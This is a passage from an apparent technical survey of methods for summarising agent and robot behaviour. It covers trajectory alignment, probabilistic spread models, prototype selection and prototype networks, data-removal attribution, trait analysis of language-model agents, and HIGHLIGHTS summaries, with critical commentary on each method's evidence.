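Here z is the hidden flight, y is one demonstration, and f is a rough model of how the helicopter moves from one moment to the next. The time map τ(j) gives the hidden step that corresponds to recorded step j, and it advances by one, two or three hidden steps with each recorded step. The hidden flight has twice as many steps as the average demonstration, so an advance of two is the normal pace. Because τ always advances, a stalled run can't stay matched to one step of the reference, as it can in DTW.

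The time maps and the hidden flight would each be easy to estimate if we knew the other. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) alternates between estimating what is hidden and refitting the model to that estimate. Osa and colleagues describe a later version for surgical robots. It first stretches every demonstration evenly to a common length. A *Kalman smoother*, which combines noisy measurements with a model of motion, then estimates the hidden run from all the demonstrations together. The algorithm re-estimates the noise levels, uses DTW to realign each demonstration to the hidden run, and repeats. Each demonstration has its own noise level, so an erratic one has less influence on the result.

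The output is a reference run, a time map for each demonstration and the estimated noise. Stanford University published videos that show the aligned demonstrations flying together, with the inferred flight shown as a white helicopter. A viewer can see where the pilot strayed from the inferred flight and in which direction.

Coates and colleagues also corrected for known faults in the demonstrations. The pilot's helicopter drifted sideways during flips, so they added a slowly changing drift term for each demonstration and built in the assumption that a good flip stays in one place. The autonomous helicopter then flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the method recovered a good trajectory, but a summary of how the pilot flies should include the drift. The EM method estimates the demonstrator's intended trajectory, and only the time maps, drift and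 noise terms show how far the actual runs fell short of it.

A reference run is also useful for following new runs. *An Alignment-Based Approach to Learning Motions from Demonstrations* (2025) computes the probability that each moment of a robot's run so far corresponds to each step of the mean run. If two steps have similar probabilities for the same moment, the alignment there is uncertain, which a single DTW path would not show.

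### Four ways to represent spread

*Gaussian mixture regression* takes the aligned runs as a collection of points, each with a time and a position. It covers them with a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds and computes the expected position at each time:

x̂(t) = Σₖ hₖ(t) · [ mₖ + sₖ(t − tₖ) ]

Cloud k is centred at time tₖ and position mₖ and has slope sₖ. Its weight hₖ(t) is its share of the total at time t. The result is a smooth path with a band around it, and the clouds widen where the runs differ.

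Braglia and colleagues used five clouds on recordings of 21 hand-guided symbols, each traced six times. Adding more clouds barely improved the result, but aligning the runs helped more. The largest gap between the typical path and the demonstrations averaged 0.024 without alignment, 0.021 after DTW and 0.020 after arc-length resampling. A score for the whole path fell much more, from 1.34 without alignment to 0.96 after DTW and 0.09 after resampling. That score is a DTW total, so some of the drop after resampling may come from those paths having fewer points. They found that the result after DTW depended strongly on which run they aligned the others to, and that this choice often needed adjusting by hand.

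*Probabilistic movement primitives* (ProMPs) describe each whole run by a short list of weights. Osa and colleagues give the model as

x(t) = Ψ(t)ᵀω + ε

where Ψ(t) holds the values at time t of some fixed curves, typically a row of overlapping bumps, ω holds the weight of each curve and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σₓ. A least-squares fit gives one ω per aligned run. The mean μ and covariance Σ of these weights then determine the distribution at every moment:

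x(t) ~ N( Ψ(t)ᵀμ, Ψ(t)ᵀΣΨ(t) + Σₓ )

The covariance records how different parts of a run vary together. For example, a gripper might move in a straight line, with one weight for its starting height and one for its final height, each with variance 1. Its height halfway along is the mean of the two. The variance there is 1 if runs that start high end equally high, and 0 (leaving out the noise) if they end equally low, because all runs then cross at the same point. A reader can also fix one point of a run and estimate the rest, such as where the arm releases the cup in runs that pass high over the counter.

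Estimating the covariance of the weights takes more data than computing a plain band. With ten weights for each of seven joints, the covariance has 2,485 separate entries, but five kitchen runs can vary around their mean in at most four independent directions. The mean may be usable, but most of the correlations are unreliable.

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) represents a run as a series of stages that we can't observe directly. One matrix gives the probability of moving from each stage to another, and a second gives the probability of each observation in each stage. Kumra and Sahin (2018), in *Collaborative Robot Learning from Demonstrations using Hidden Markov Model State Distribution*, recorded people guiding the arms of a Baxter robot. Their program picked out key points such as sharp corners, grouped nearby ones and gave each group a symbol. It then fitted an HMM in which a run could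 stay in its stage, move to the next or skip one, but never go back. Finally, it drew a smooth path from the most probable sequence of stages, using dynamic time warping (DTW) for the timing.

The fitted probabilities show which stages runs tend to linger in and which they sometimes skip. But the stages depend on fourteen thresholds that Kumra and Sahin set by experiment. The model misses features of the movement if the program finds too few key points, and fits the quirks of individual recordings if the program finds too many. Osa and colleagues note that models with few stages are good for recognising a movement but may be too coarse to reproduce it.

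*Spatiotemporal tubes* are the simplest of these to look at. In Das, Buereddy and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems*, the input is a set of DTW-aligned demonstrations and the output is an upper and a lower limit for each coordinate at each time:

Γ(t) = [ μ(t) − λσ(t), μ(t) + λσ(t) ]

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from a *Gaussian process*, a method that fits a smooth curve and estimates the uncertainty around it. A standard Gaussian process assumes a constant noise level. Arduengo and colleagues showed that this assumption makes the band too narrow in some phases of a task and too wide in others, so both teams let the noise vary with time. Because the limits depend on time, a tube can also handle a figure of eight, where the robot passes through the crossing twice in different directions.

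Das and colleagues used 15 demonstrations and set λ to 1.2, which they describe as capturing about 77% of the variation. That is the share of a normal distribution within 1.2 standard deviations of its mean, so about a quarter of the recorded positions can lie outside the tube at any moment. Their robot arm had seven joints, and if these varied independently, all seven would be inside their limits only 16% of the time. Joints usually move together, so the true figure should be higher, but the tube may still not enclose every demonstration. A larger λ widens the tube to enclose more of them but makes it less informative.

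A wide band from a Gaussian process can also mean there is little data at that point. Arduengo and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the variation between runs, which makes sense for a robot that should be cautious in both cases. A behaviour summary should separate the two, because "the arm does this in different ways" and "we have hardly seen the arm do this" are different findings.

### What a narrow band means

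Das and colleagues read a narrow tube as a sign that the task requires precision there, as in threading a needle, and a wide one as a sign of freedom to move. *TSD* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to find the important parts of demonstrations. It aligns the runs, then measures how far each recorded position is from its neighbours in other runs at about the same time. It takes positions that are close together as a sign of a precise operation.

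This is plausible for a person who has practised the task, since people have little reason to be careful in empty space. In the drawing of a letter W, the tube of Das and colleagues widened along the straight strokes and narrowed at the corners. It was also narrow at the start, which they attribute to all the demonstrations beginning from nearly the same position. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation for low spread at the beginning and end of a book-fetching task. The experimenters had fixed the position in both cases, so the spread there doesn't measure how precise the robot needed to be.

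Zhao and colleagues' training results offer some support for the usual reading that low spread marks the important parts of a task. Robot policies trained on the segments they selected did as well as or better than policies trained on all the data, with 25% less data on average. But their detector also gives extra weight to slow movements and selects fast turns, so these results don't test low spread alone. They added the fast turns because swerving around an obstacle can matter as much as a precise grasp, so wide spread doesn't prove that a segment is unimportant.

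Suppose the gripper comes down on the cup from directly above in all five kitchen runs, within two millimetres of the same line. The cup may be so fragile that no other grasp works, the arm may have copied the teacher's habit of reaching from above, or the cup may have stood on the same spot every time. As with the bowl beside the coffee cup, we couldn't tell which explanation is right from more recordings of the same arrangement.

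Moving the cup and the arm's starting position tests whether the setup was responsible. If the gripper's path varies across the counter but stays within two millimetres when measured from the cup, the arm is following the cup rather than a fixed spot. Recording other teachers, or asking the first one to try a different grasp, tests whether the teacher's habit was responsible. If someone succeeds from the side, the task doesn't require an approach from above.

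Measuring the tolerance requires deliberately shifting the gripper, by five millimetres and then ten, and recording whether the grasp still works. If it fails, the cup may be impossible to grasp from that position, or the learned policy may simply never have seen it. Letting a person or a different controller finish the grasp would help distinguish the two.

Spread can also be low because of how a trained policy is run. If the policy is deterministic and always starts from the same state in a simulator without randomness, every run is identical. The band then has zero width throughout, and recording more runs adds no information.

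### Two routes past an obstacle

Averaging routes that pass an obstacle on opposite sides can give a path through it. If the obstacle is at 0 and half the runs pass it at +1 and half at −1, their average position is 0.

Better alignment doesn't help, because the runs already reach the obstacle at the same stage and the difference between them is real. More data doesn't help either, because 0 correctly minimises the squared error. Its mean squared distance to the runs is 1, compared with 2 for either real route. DBA minimises the same kind of quantity and has the same problem.

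The probabilistic models can hide this problem behind a reasonable-looking band. Osa and colleagues show that least-squares fitting is equivalent to making the recorded runs as probable as possible under a Gaussian model. Such a fit heavily penalises giving any recorded run a low probability, so a single bell curve covering both +1 and −1 must be wide, and its peak is at 0, where no run went. Gaussian mixture regression may fit a separate Gaussian to each route, but its formula then averages the two centres and returns 0 again. An HMM can keep both routes if it has separate stages for them, although a path drawn from its single most probable sequence shows only one.

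An uneven split between routes can also produce an unsafe tube. In the kitchen, four runs pass in front of the jug and run 5 passes behind it. With +1 for the front and −1 for the back, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so a tube with λ = 1.2 extends from −0.36 to 1.56. If the jug occupies the space from −0.3 to 0.3, the tube contains the entire jug and excludes run 5. An arm could stay inside the tube and still knock the jug over. Das and colleagues avoid this by using demonstrations that follow the same overall path, but a learned agent's recorded runs may not do so.

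Comparing the standard deviation with the distance from each position to its nearest neighbour can reveal the problem. When runs split into two tight bundles, the standard deviation is large but the distance to the nearest neighbour is very small for most positions. A plot of the individual runs at that step shows a gap in the middle. Another check is the distance from the average to the nearest real run, which is 1 in the even case, although the runs on each side nearly coincide.

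Runs need grouping before averaging if a mixture of two of them would not be a possible or sensible run. Examples include routes on opposite sides of an obstacle, runs that perform steps in a different order, and successful runs mixed with stalled ones. Runs that differ only in pace don't need grouping, because alignment corrects for differences in pace, and neither do small variations on one path. If there is only empty space between two bundles of runs, their average is safe to execute, but the agent never takes that path, so a summary should show the two bundles separately.

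## Grouping runs and choosing real examples as prototypes

When an agent does a task in several ways, a program can sort the agent's runs into groups and pick one real run from each group to show. The program starts with a table of distances between every pair of runs, which it can calculate using DTW or edit distance. Each entry in the invented table below is the average gap in centimetres between two aligned gripper paths from the kitchen.

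| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 0 |

For all five runs the medoid, the run with the smallest total distance to the others, is run 3, with a total of 20. *k-medoids* clustering extends this to k groups. It looks for the set M of k runs that minimises

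L(M) = Σᵢ min_{m∈M} d(i, m)

where d(i, m) is the distance between runs i and m, and each run counts only its distance to the nearest member of M. A simple algorithm starts with any k runs, assigns every other run to the nearest one, replaces each medoid with the most central member of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. As with DBA, it is worth trying several starts.

With two groups, run 5 is in its own group and run 3 represents the other four, which cuts the total from 20 to 6. A third group only lowers it to 4, and three different ways of splitting runs 1 to 4 give that same total, so there is probably no real third group.

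A medoid is a recorded run, so it can't pass through the jug as an average of runs can. Medoids also work for sequences of tool names, which can't be averaged. But if half the runs go in front of the jug and half go behind it, a single medoid shows only one of the routes. A summary should therefore show how many runs each medoid represents.

### What counts as typical

The groups depend on the distance used to compare runs. If we compare the five runs by how long they took (12, 14, 15, 20 and 18 seconds) instead of by path, the best two groups are runs 1 to 3 and runs 4 and 5. A viewer would learn that the arm is sometimes quick and sometimes slow, but run 4, which went in front of the jug, could be the prototype for run 5, the only run that went behind it. Both groupings are correct for their distances, so a summary needs to name the distance used.

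The number of groups matters just as much. A common way to choose it is the *silhouette score*, which compares a run's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For run 3 in the two-group version by path, a is 2 and b is 14, so s is 0.86. One computes the average score for several values of k and keeps the k with the highest average. By the usual convention, a run alone in its group scores 0, so the silhouette score tends to discourage groups for behaviour that occurred only once.

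Larger groups can hide rare behaviour too. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) used silhouette scores in *TREX* to group short stretches of movement by simulated robots. A plot of one of their groups shows at least two separate clumps, and they warn that the method can miss less frequent behaviours.

One remedy is to show *criticisms*, examples chosen because no prototype fits them. The simplest choice is the run farthest from its nearest medoid. If run 3 is the only prototype, the criticism is run 5, which is 14 centimetres away from it. If there are two prototypes, run 5 is one of them, and every other run is within 2 centimetres of its medoid. So the number of prototypes, k, determines whether the viewer sees run 5's trip behind the jug as an exception or as a second strategy.

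In a larger set, the ten runs farthest from the prototypes might all show the same crash. To avoid this, one can pick criticisms one at a time, measuring each candidate's distance from the earlier picks as well as from the prototypes. Some criticisms will be sensor faults, but a reader can usually dismiss those quickly.

### Prototype networks

A medoid only shows what the agent did. A *prototype network* uses examples to predict or choose the next action. An encoder turns the current state into a list of numbers, and the network measures how close that list is to each stored prototype. It then scores each action with a weighted sum of these similarities and outputs the action with the highest score.

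Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoX*, built such a network to explain agents that play video games. Their prototypes are single game states, each made of the last few frames, rather than whole runs. The similarity and the score for action a are

sim(x, p) = exp( −β‖z(x) − p‖ )

score(a) = Σₚ w(a, p) · sim(x, p)

where z(x) is the encoded state, p is a prototype and β is 0.05. Suppose Mario stands before a pipe. A prototype of jumping a pipe is at distance 10, one of jumping a hole is at 20, and one of running on open ground is at 40. The similarities are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14. With invented weights of 10, 10 and −5, "jump" scores about 9.1. With weights of −5, −5 and 10, "run" scores about −3.5. The network picks "jump", and the viewer can see that the pipe contributed most.

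ProtoX's training algorithm picks the prototypes. They begin as adjustable points in the encoder's space, and every 25 passes through the data the algorithm moves each one to the nearest real state. It then merges duplicates, which reduced the prototypes for the first Mario level from 350 to 17. ProtoX needs only recordings, in this case 30,000 pairs of a state and the agent's action.

Ragodos and colleagues measured fidelity as how often ProtoX chose the same action as the agent on 10,000 new states. They also tested ProtoX on moments when the agent had just changed its action. Comparing ProtoX with an ordinary neural network trained on the same recordings, but without prototypes, shows how much accuracy is lost by making the model explainable.

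| Game | Prototypes | ProtoX, all states | ProtoX, action changes | Ordinary network, all states | Ordinary network, action changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 33 | 95% | 84% | 95% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 42 | 96% | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Mario 1-1 | 17 | 93% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Mario 8-3 | 12 | 95% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

The results at action changes are more informative because an agent often repeats its last action, so a model can score well by predicting repetition. In Seaquest, ProtoX's error rate rises from 4% to 13% at action changes, while the ordinary network's stays at 1% to 2%.

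A prototype can also be part of a run. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, used ten real patient histories, each cut off at a particular moment, to model how doctors treat sepsis. For a new patient, the model compares the patient's history so far with these ten and predicts the treatment from the two most similar. The model was about as accurate as models without prototypes.

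The prototypes also helped Matsson and Johansson examine a suspicious result. Standard estimates from the hospital data suggested that giving sepsis patients no drugs would work better than following the doctors' decisions. With the prototypes, they could split a policy's estimated value by prototype, so that a medical expert could see which kinds of patient accounted for it.

### Who picks the prototypes

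*Prototype-wrapper networks* (PW-Nets; Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) keep a trained agent's encoder and replace its last layer with comparisons to prototypes that people choose, such as a good example of braking. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) also uses human-designed prototypes, for a system that decides when to charge and discharge batteries and hydrogen storage. It is harder for people to choose prototypes for a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls, whose states are long lists of numbers.

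*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) automates the choice of prototypes. The method runs the agent, records its encoded states and labels each with the agent's action. For continuous controls, the label is the strongest component of the action, such as "brake". A small network learns to place states with the same label close together, around one movable point per label, while preserving the local shape of the data. The real state nearest each point becomes the prototype for that action, and a PW-Net uses these prototypes as fixed examples.

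The table gives average rewards. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic prototypes | Cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −1.6 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | −19.5 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | −105.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | −423.4 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 | not reported |
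| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | not reported |

Automatic prototypes do about as well as the alternatives, but the table is weak evidence that they beat human choices. People picked PW-Net's prototypes by looking in only two of the six tasks, Car Racing and Pong, and Vamshi and Yang copied those scores from the earlier paper. In the other four tasks, PW-Net's prototypes came from a fixed rule.

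The last column shows the results of using the centres of k-means clusters, which are averages, as prototypes. These averaged prototypes failed badly in all four tasks that have results. Vamshi and Yang report no scores for medoids, which are real states, so we can't tell whether using them would have fixed the problem.

Reward also doesn't measure fidelity, because two players can earn the same score in different ways. Vamshi and Yang don't report how often the wrapped network and the original agent choose the same action. In Pong, the wrapped network scored 15.0 and the original agent 12.1, so they must have played differently. If people keep the original agent, the prototypes may therefore not describe how it plays. This isn't a problem if they deploy the wrapped network, which uses the prototypes to pick actions.

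### Similar to whom?

Explaining by example relies on the viewer seeing what the example and the current state have in common. Closeness in a hidden layer doesn't guarantee this, because the layer encodes whatever features training made useful, and two states can be close there for reasons no viewer would guess.

Ragodos and colleagues tried to build visual similarity into their encoder. They trained it to place a state near others that occur at almost the same time and get the same action, and farther from neighbours in time that get a different action. They also trained it to separate these neighbours from states that occur much earlier or later. They then added a layer that can shift states slightly to bring together those that need the same action for a similar reason. Before this layer, the states nearest to a jump over a hole were other jumps over the hole, but after it they also included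 jumps over a green pipe, a connection a person would readily accept.

Other matches made less sense. Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always dies at the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal moment to a state at the start of the level, with no enemy in sight. When they covered parts of the prototype image to see how the match changed, only the blue sky affected the similarity.

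The ProtoX paper concludes that the agent fails because it looks only at the sky. This doesn't follow, because ProtoX has its own encoder and never examines the agent's network. ProtoX can copy an agent that never jumps while learning little about enemies, so the focus on the sky may only show how ProtoX copies the agent. PW-Nets use the agent's own encoder, so their similarities are closer to the agent's, but the agent wasn't trained to learn an encoding that people would find natural.

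Some prototypes don't show the relevant information. The Seaquest agent learned to shoot at enemies before they appeared on screen, so some of its prototypes show a submarine firing with no enemy in view.

Vamshi and Yang tested whether prototypes help people by asking two groups of 25 to rate how safely the car would drive in 20 situations. One group saw automatically chosen prototypes and the other got no explanation. The groups gave similar ratings for the ten ordinary situations, in which the car drove safely. The car failed in the other ten, which had new road types or red obstacles, and the group with prototypes was better at predicting this. But because the car failed in every unusual situation, the prototypes may have helped by showing what a normal track looks like, without teaching anyone how the car makes decisions. When participants rated the examples, they slightly preferred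 human-chosen ones for every action except accelerating.

A more direct test of similarity would be to show people a prototype's nearest states along with one state from elsewhere and ask them to pick the one that doesn't belong. If they fail, they can't see what the grouped states have in common.

### Removing runs to find causes

Even when everyone agrees that a run resembles certain demonstrations, the resemblance doesn't show why the agent behaves as it does. Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen goes behind a jug, and the closest demonstrations do too. They may have taught the arm this route, or it may have learned to avoid jugs from other demonstrations and would have gone behind this one without the closest ones. To find out, we can remove the closest demonstrations, retrain the arm and see which way it goes.

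Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2023. They retrained agents without particular groups of training runs and attributed the changes in behaviour to the missing runs. Rajapakse and colleagues adapted it in TREX to agents that balance two goals, such as speed and saving energy:

1. Record 25 runs of a trained expert agent for each balance between the goals, with 5% random actions.
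2. Cut the runs into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, encode each piece with the expert's own network and group the encodings.
3. Train a smaller policy on all the pieces, then train further policies that each leave out one group.
4. Compare how well the policies achieve each goal.

Their clearest result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with speed and energy weighted equally. The changes below are relative to the smaller policy trained on all the pieces.

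| Group removed | What the robot does in it | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | small, slow hops | +34% | −15% |
| 1 | long, fast strides | +24% | −6% |
| 2 | long, fast strides | −29% | +11% |

Removing the slow hops made the robot faster and less efficient, as one would expect from the clips. (The paper's discussion states the reverse, but its table is consistent with its description of the clips.) Removing group 1 also made the robot faster, which is more surprising because the clips in that group show fast strides, so a viewer would expect the robot to slow down without them.

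We shouldn't read too much into that surprise, because Rajapakse and colleagues report one result per policy, with no repeated training to show how much the scores vary by chance. Removing a group also leaves less training data, so a fair comparison would remove the same number of pieces at random. They recognise part of this problem in Ant, a four-legged robot that scores for distance in two directions. Removing one group reduced both scores by about 13% to 14%, which could mean the group was important or the remaining data were poor. The clips showed the robot moving quickly along the diagonal, which favours the first explanation.

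TREX also tests an imitator trained on the expert's recordings. Removing a group of recordings therefore shows what the imitator learns from that group, but not what shaped the expert, which never trained on them. The imitator doesn't always perform like the expert. In a swimming task with equal weights, the expert scored 130 for speed and the imitator 100, a gap as large as some effects of removing a group.

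Removal can also miss causes. If two groups of demonstrations both teach the arm to go behind the jug, removing either one alone changes nothing, although removing both would. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because each test requires training another policy.

### Grouping language-model agents

Language-model agents do very different tasks, so their runs often can't be sensibly aligned step by step. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) reduced each run to a list of features and looked for traits that distinguish models. They collected 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks. After removing unsuitable runs, such as those with too few steps, they kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). This left 27,803 runs by 80 models.

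Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled all 947,383 steps. It selected up to three short quotes from each step and sorted them into ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning, retrieving information and executing. From the labels, the researchers computed 211 features, including how often planning follows evaluation and how much reasoning happens early in a run. A dictionary-based program added 107 features of the agent's language, such as its use of "we" and "please".

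The features were then statistically adjusted for task and harness and put through three tests. A feature had to give similar results in two random halves of a model's runs on a task, rank models similarly across tasks, and vary enough between models. Of 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those also passed the second, and 79 passed all three.

*Factor analysis* then looked for a few hidden quantities that would explain why some features rise and fall together. It models the table of correlations between features, R, as

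R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Λ records how strongly each feature depends on each factor and Ψ is the variation unique to each feature. The researchers kept only factors that explained more than random data of the same size would. They found two in the behaviour features and four in the language features.

The behaviour factors are "planful" (the agent keeps saying what it will do next) and "deliberate" (it analyses what it has seen before acting). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most planful model and GPT-5.1 the least. The language factors are "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist", but these names can be misleading. For example, an agent is called "responsible" if it writes "we", "you" and "thanks", whether or not it acts responsibly.

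The behaviour factors stayed almost the same when the researchers left out each of the 12 task types in turn, but the "Absolutist" factor changed considerably without the software engineering tasks.

The labels are a bigger concern. A person labelled 56 steps from eight runs, and their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, and the two behaviour factors depend heavily on these labels. The person found planning in 11 steps and GPT-OSS-120B in 22. A labeller can make the same mistakes consistently, so the factors may still reflect stable differences between models, but we can't be confident that "planful" measures planning as people understand it.

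A factor score also doesn't show what an agent did. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their scores with excerpts from three models at the same point in the same task, when a build fails because there is no compiler. One could do this systematically by showing each model's real run closest to its average score, along with a criticism.

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compare agents without labels and without running them. They take a fixed set of recorded runs and ask how likely each agent would have been to take each recorded action, given everything that had happened up to that point. For agent i, the coordinate for recorded step t is

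zᵢ(t) = ( ℓᵢ(t) − ℓ̄ᵢ ) / √M

where ℓᵢ(t) is the logarithm of that probability, ℓ̄ᵢ is the agent's average over all steps and M is the number of steps. Two agents are close if their coordinates are close. Subtracting the average removes general confidence. If one agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, their coordinates are identical.

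To check the distances, the researchers ran eight models on household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld and measured directly how much their runs differed. The distances ranked the 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order as the direct measurements, with a rank correlation of 0.95. However, the distances overestimated the differences by a median factor of 7.5, so they are useful for finding an agent's nearest neighbours but unreliable for measuring how much two agents differ.

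A larger map covers 100 open-weight models, using 500 recorded ALFWorld runs. One example compares a model with its five nearest neighbours on the map and the five models closest to it in size. All eleven models completed the task. Four of the five neighbours took the same short route, while three of the five models closest in size took longer ones.

The map also predicted success rates for models whose test results it didn't include. In ALFWorld, predictions from a model's nearest neighbours on the map had a correlation of 0.88 with actual success, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, the correlations were 0.28 for neighbours and 0.64 for size. Fujikawa and colleagues built the map entirely from household tasks, and agents that behave alike on those tasks may behave differently on a website.

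## Selecting decisive moments from a learned policy

Even in a well-chosen example run, the agent's choice of action makes little difference at most steps. A self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour and then have two seconds to avoid a pedestrian. Someone deciding whether to trust the car needs to see those two seconds. Several methods therefore select only the moments when the choice of action matters most.

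Amir and Amir (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm in *HIGHLIGHTS*. They compare its output to sports scouts' videos of a player's best moments, except that a summary of an agent should also include its failures.

### How HIGHLIGHTS works

HIGHLIGHTS scores each state by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values of the available actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For the kitchen arm, the score is 0.90 with the cup over the edge of the counter and 0 in empty air. Saulières traces this notion of state importance to Clouse's 1996 work. Researchers had also used it to decide when one agent should advise another.

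The algorithm works as follows, with the settings from the original experiments:

1. Run the agent in a simulator and keep the latest 40 steps in memory.
2. Score the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, or the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, start a new clip. If there are already five, drop the lowest-scoring one.
4. Let the agent continue for ten steps, then save the latest 40 steps as the clip. It shows 29 steps before the chosen state and ten after it.
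5. Choose no other state for 50 steps, so that clips don't overlap.
6. Continue through 50 simulated games.

Working through the games in one pass saves time and memory, but step 5 can underrate danger that builds up gradually. The algorithm picks the first state that beats the lowest-scoring clip, then skips the more dangerous states that follow. The peak may still appear in the ten steps after the chosen state, but the clip keeps its early, lower score, so a moment less important than the peak can replace it later. Recording the runs first and then ranking all the states avoids this.

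HIGHLIGHTS can also fill all five clips with nearly the same situation. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant from the same paper, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher. Suppose a Pac-Man summary has two clips of Pac-Man cornered by ghosts, with scores of 90 and 85, and one of him eating a power pill, with a score of 40. If a third cornering scores 60, HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pill clip with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new cornering with one of the old ones and rejects it because it scores lower, which keeps the power pill clip in the summary. This requires a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features.

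### When the worst action is irrelevant

Suppose an agent has four possible actions with Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and 8. The score, which is the highest value minus the lowest, is 2. If the last value is −90 instead, the score rises to 100, although the other three values haven't changed. Similarly, a driver on a clear road can always swerve into the barrier, but that doesn't make every moment of the drive decisive. Amir and Amir recognise this problem and expect it to be worse when there are many actions, because an agent may never consider the worst one.

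Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, ran into this problem when they applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural networks that play the Atari version of Pacman. The 2018 game had at most four moves, but this one has nine actions, some of which often do the same thing, such as "left" and "up-left". Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent learns little about actions it rarely tries, so the Q-values of those actions can be arbitrarily low. They therefore replaced the worst action in the formula with the second best.

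A third version, from research on critical states, uses the average of all the actions. The table compares the three on invented Q-values.

| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 9, 9, −90 | 100 | 25.5 | 1 |
| 10, −90, −90, −90 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 10, 10, −90, −90 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The second-best version handles the first three rows well but fails on the last. If Pac-Man can escape a ghost with either "left" or "up-left" and every other move is fatal, the two best actions are tied and the score is 0, even though the state is an emergency. Overlapping actions can therefore make this version unreliable too, as they do the original formula. Merging equivalent actions before computing the score would fix this, but it requires knowing which ones are equivalent.

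### The Pacman experiments

Amir and Amir tested whether the clips help people tell a good player from a bad one. They trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

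In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS and from two simpler methods, one that showed the first five clips of the agent's play and one that picked clips at random. Amir and Amir report the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS were 12.09 times the odds with the first clips and 2.38 times the odds with random clips. If 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, for instance, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that about 78% chose correctly with HIGHLIGHTS.

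The comparison with random clips is more useful because the clips from the start of the game were misleading. Those clips did worst on what should have been the easiest pair, the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, apparently because the best agent took more risks then. One participant expected its risky turns to get it killed first. Against random clips, HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only for the pair of medium difficulty, the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.

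The second experiment, with 48 new participants, gave stronger results. The odds ratio against random clips was 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. On the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS with an odds ratio of 4.2, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the other two pairs.

The 4.2 figure may depend on very few clips. Participants often explained their choice by saying they had seen the weaker agent get eaten or the stronger one eat ghosts. People had also done better with plain HIGHLIGHTS on this pair in the first experiment, although the diverse version's advantage remained significant after Amir and Amir pooled the data. Diversity probably helps, but we would need more agents and more summaries of each to know how much.

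Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and these ratings didn't track accuracy. People judged the middling pair more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips in the first experiment, and were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS overall in the second, but they were no more confident in either. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out. If so, viewers' own opinions are a poor measure of whether a summary is sufficient.

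### Adding saliency maps

Clips show what an agent does but not which parts of the screen it relies on. A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision. Huber and colleagues tested whether adding them to clips helps. They trained three Pacman agents. One received the game's normal points, one received points only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it. They divided 133 people into four groups, who saw clips chosen at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without green saliency maps.

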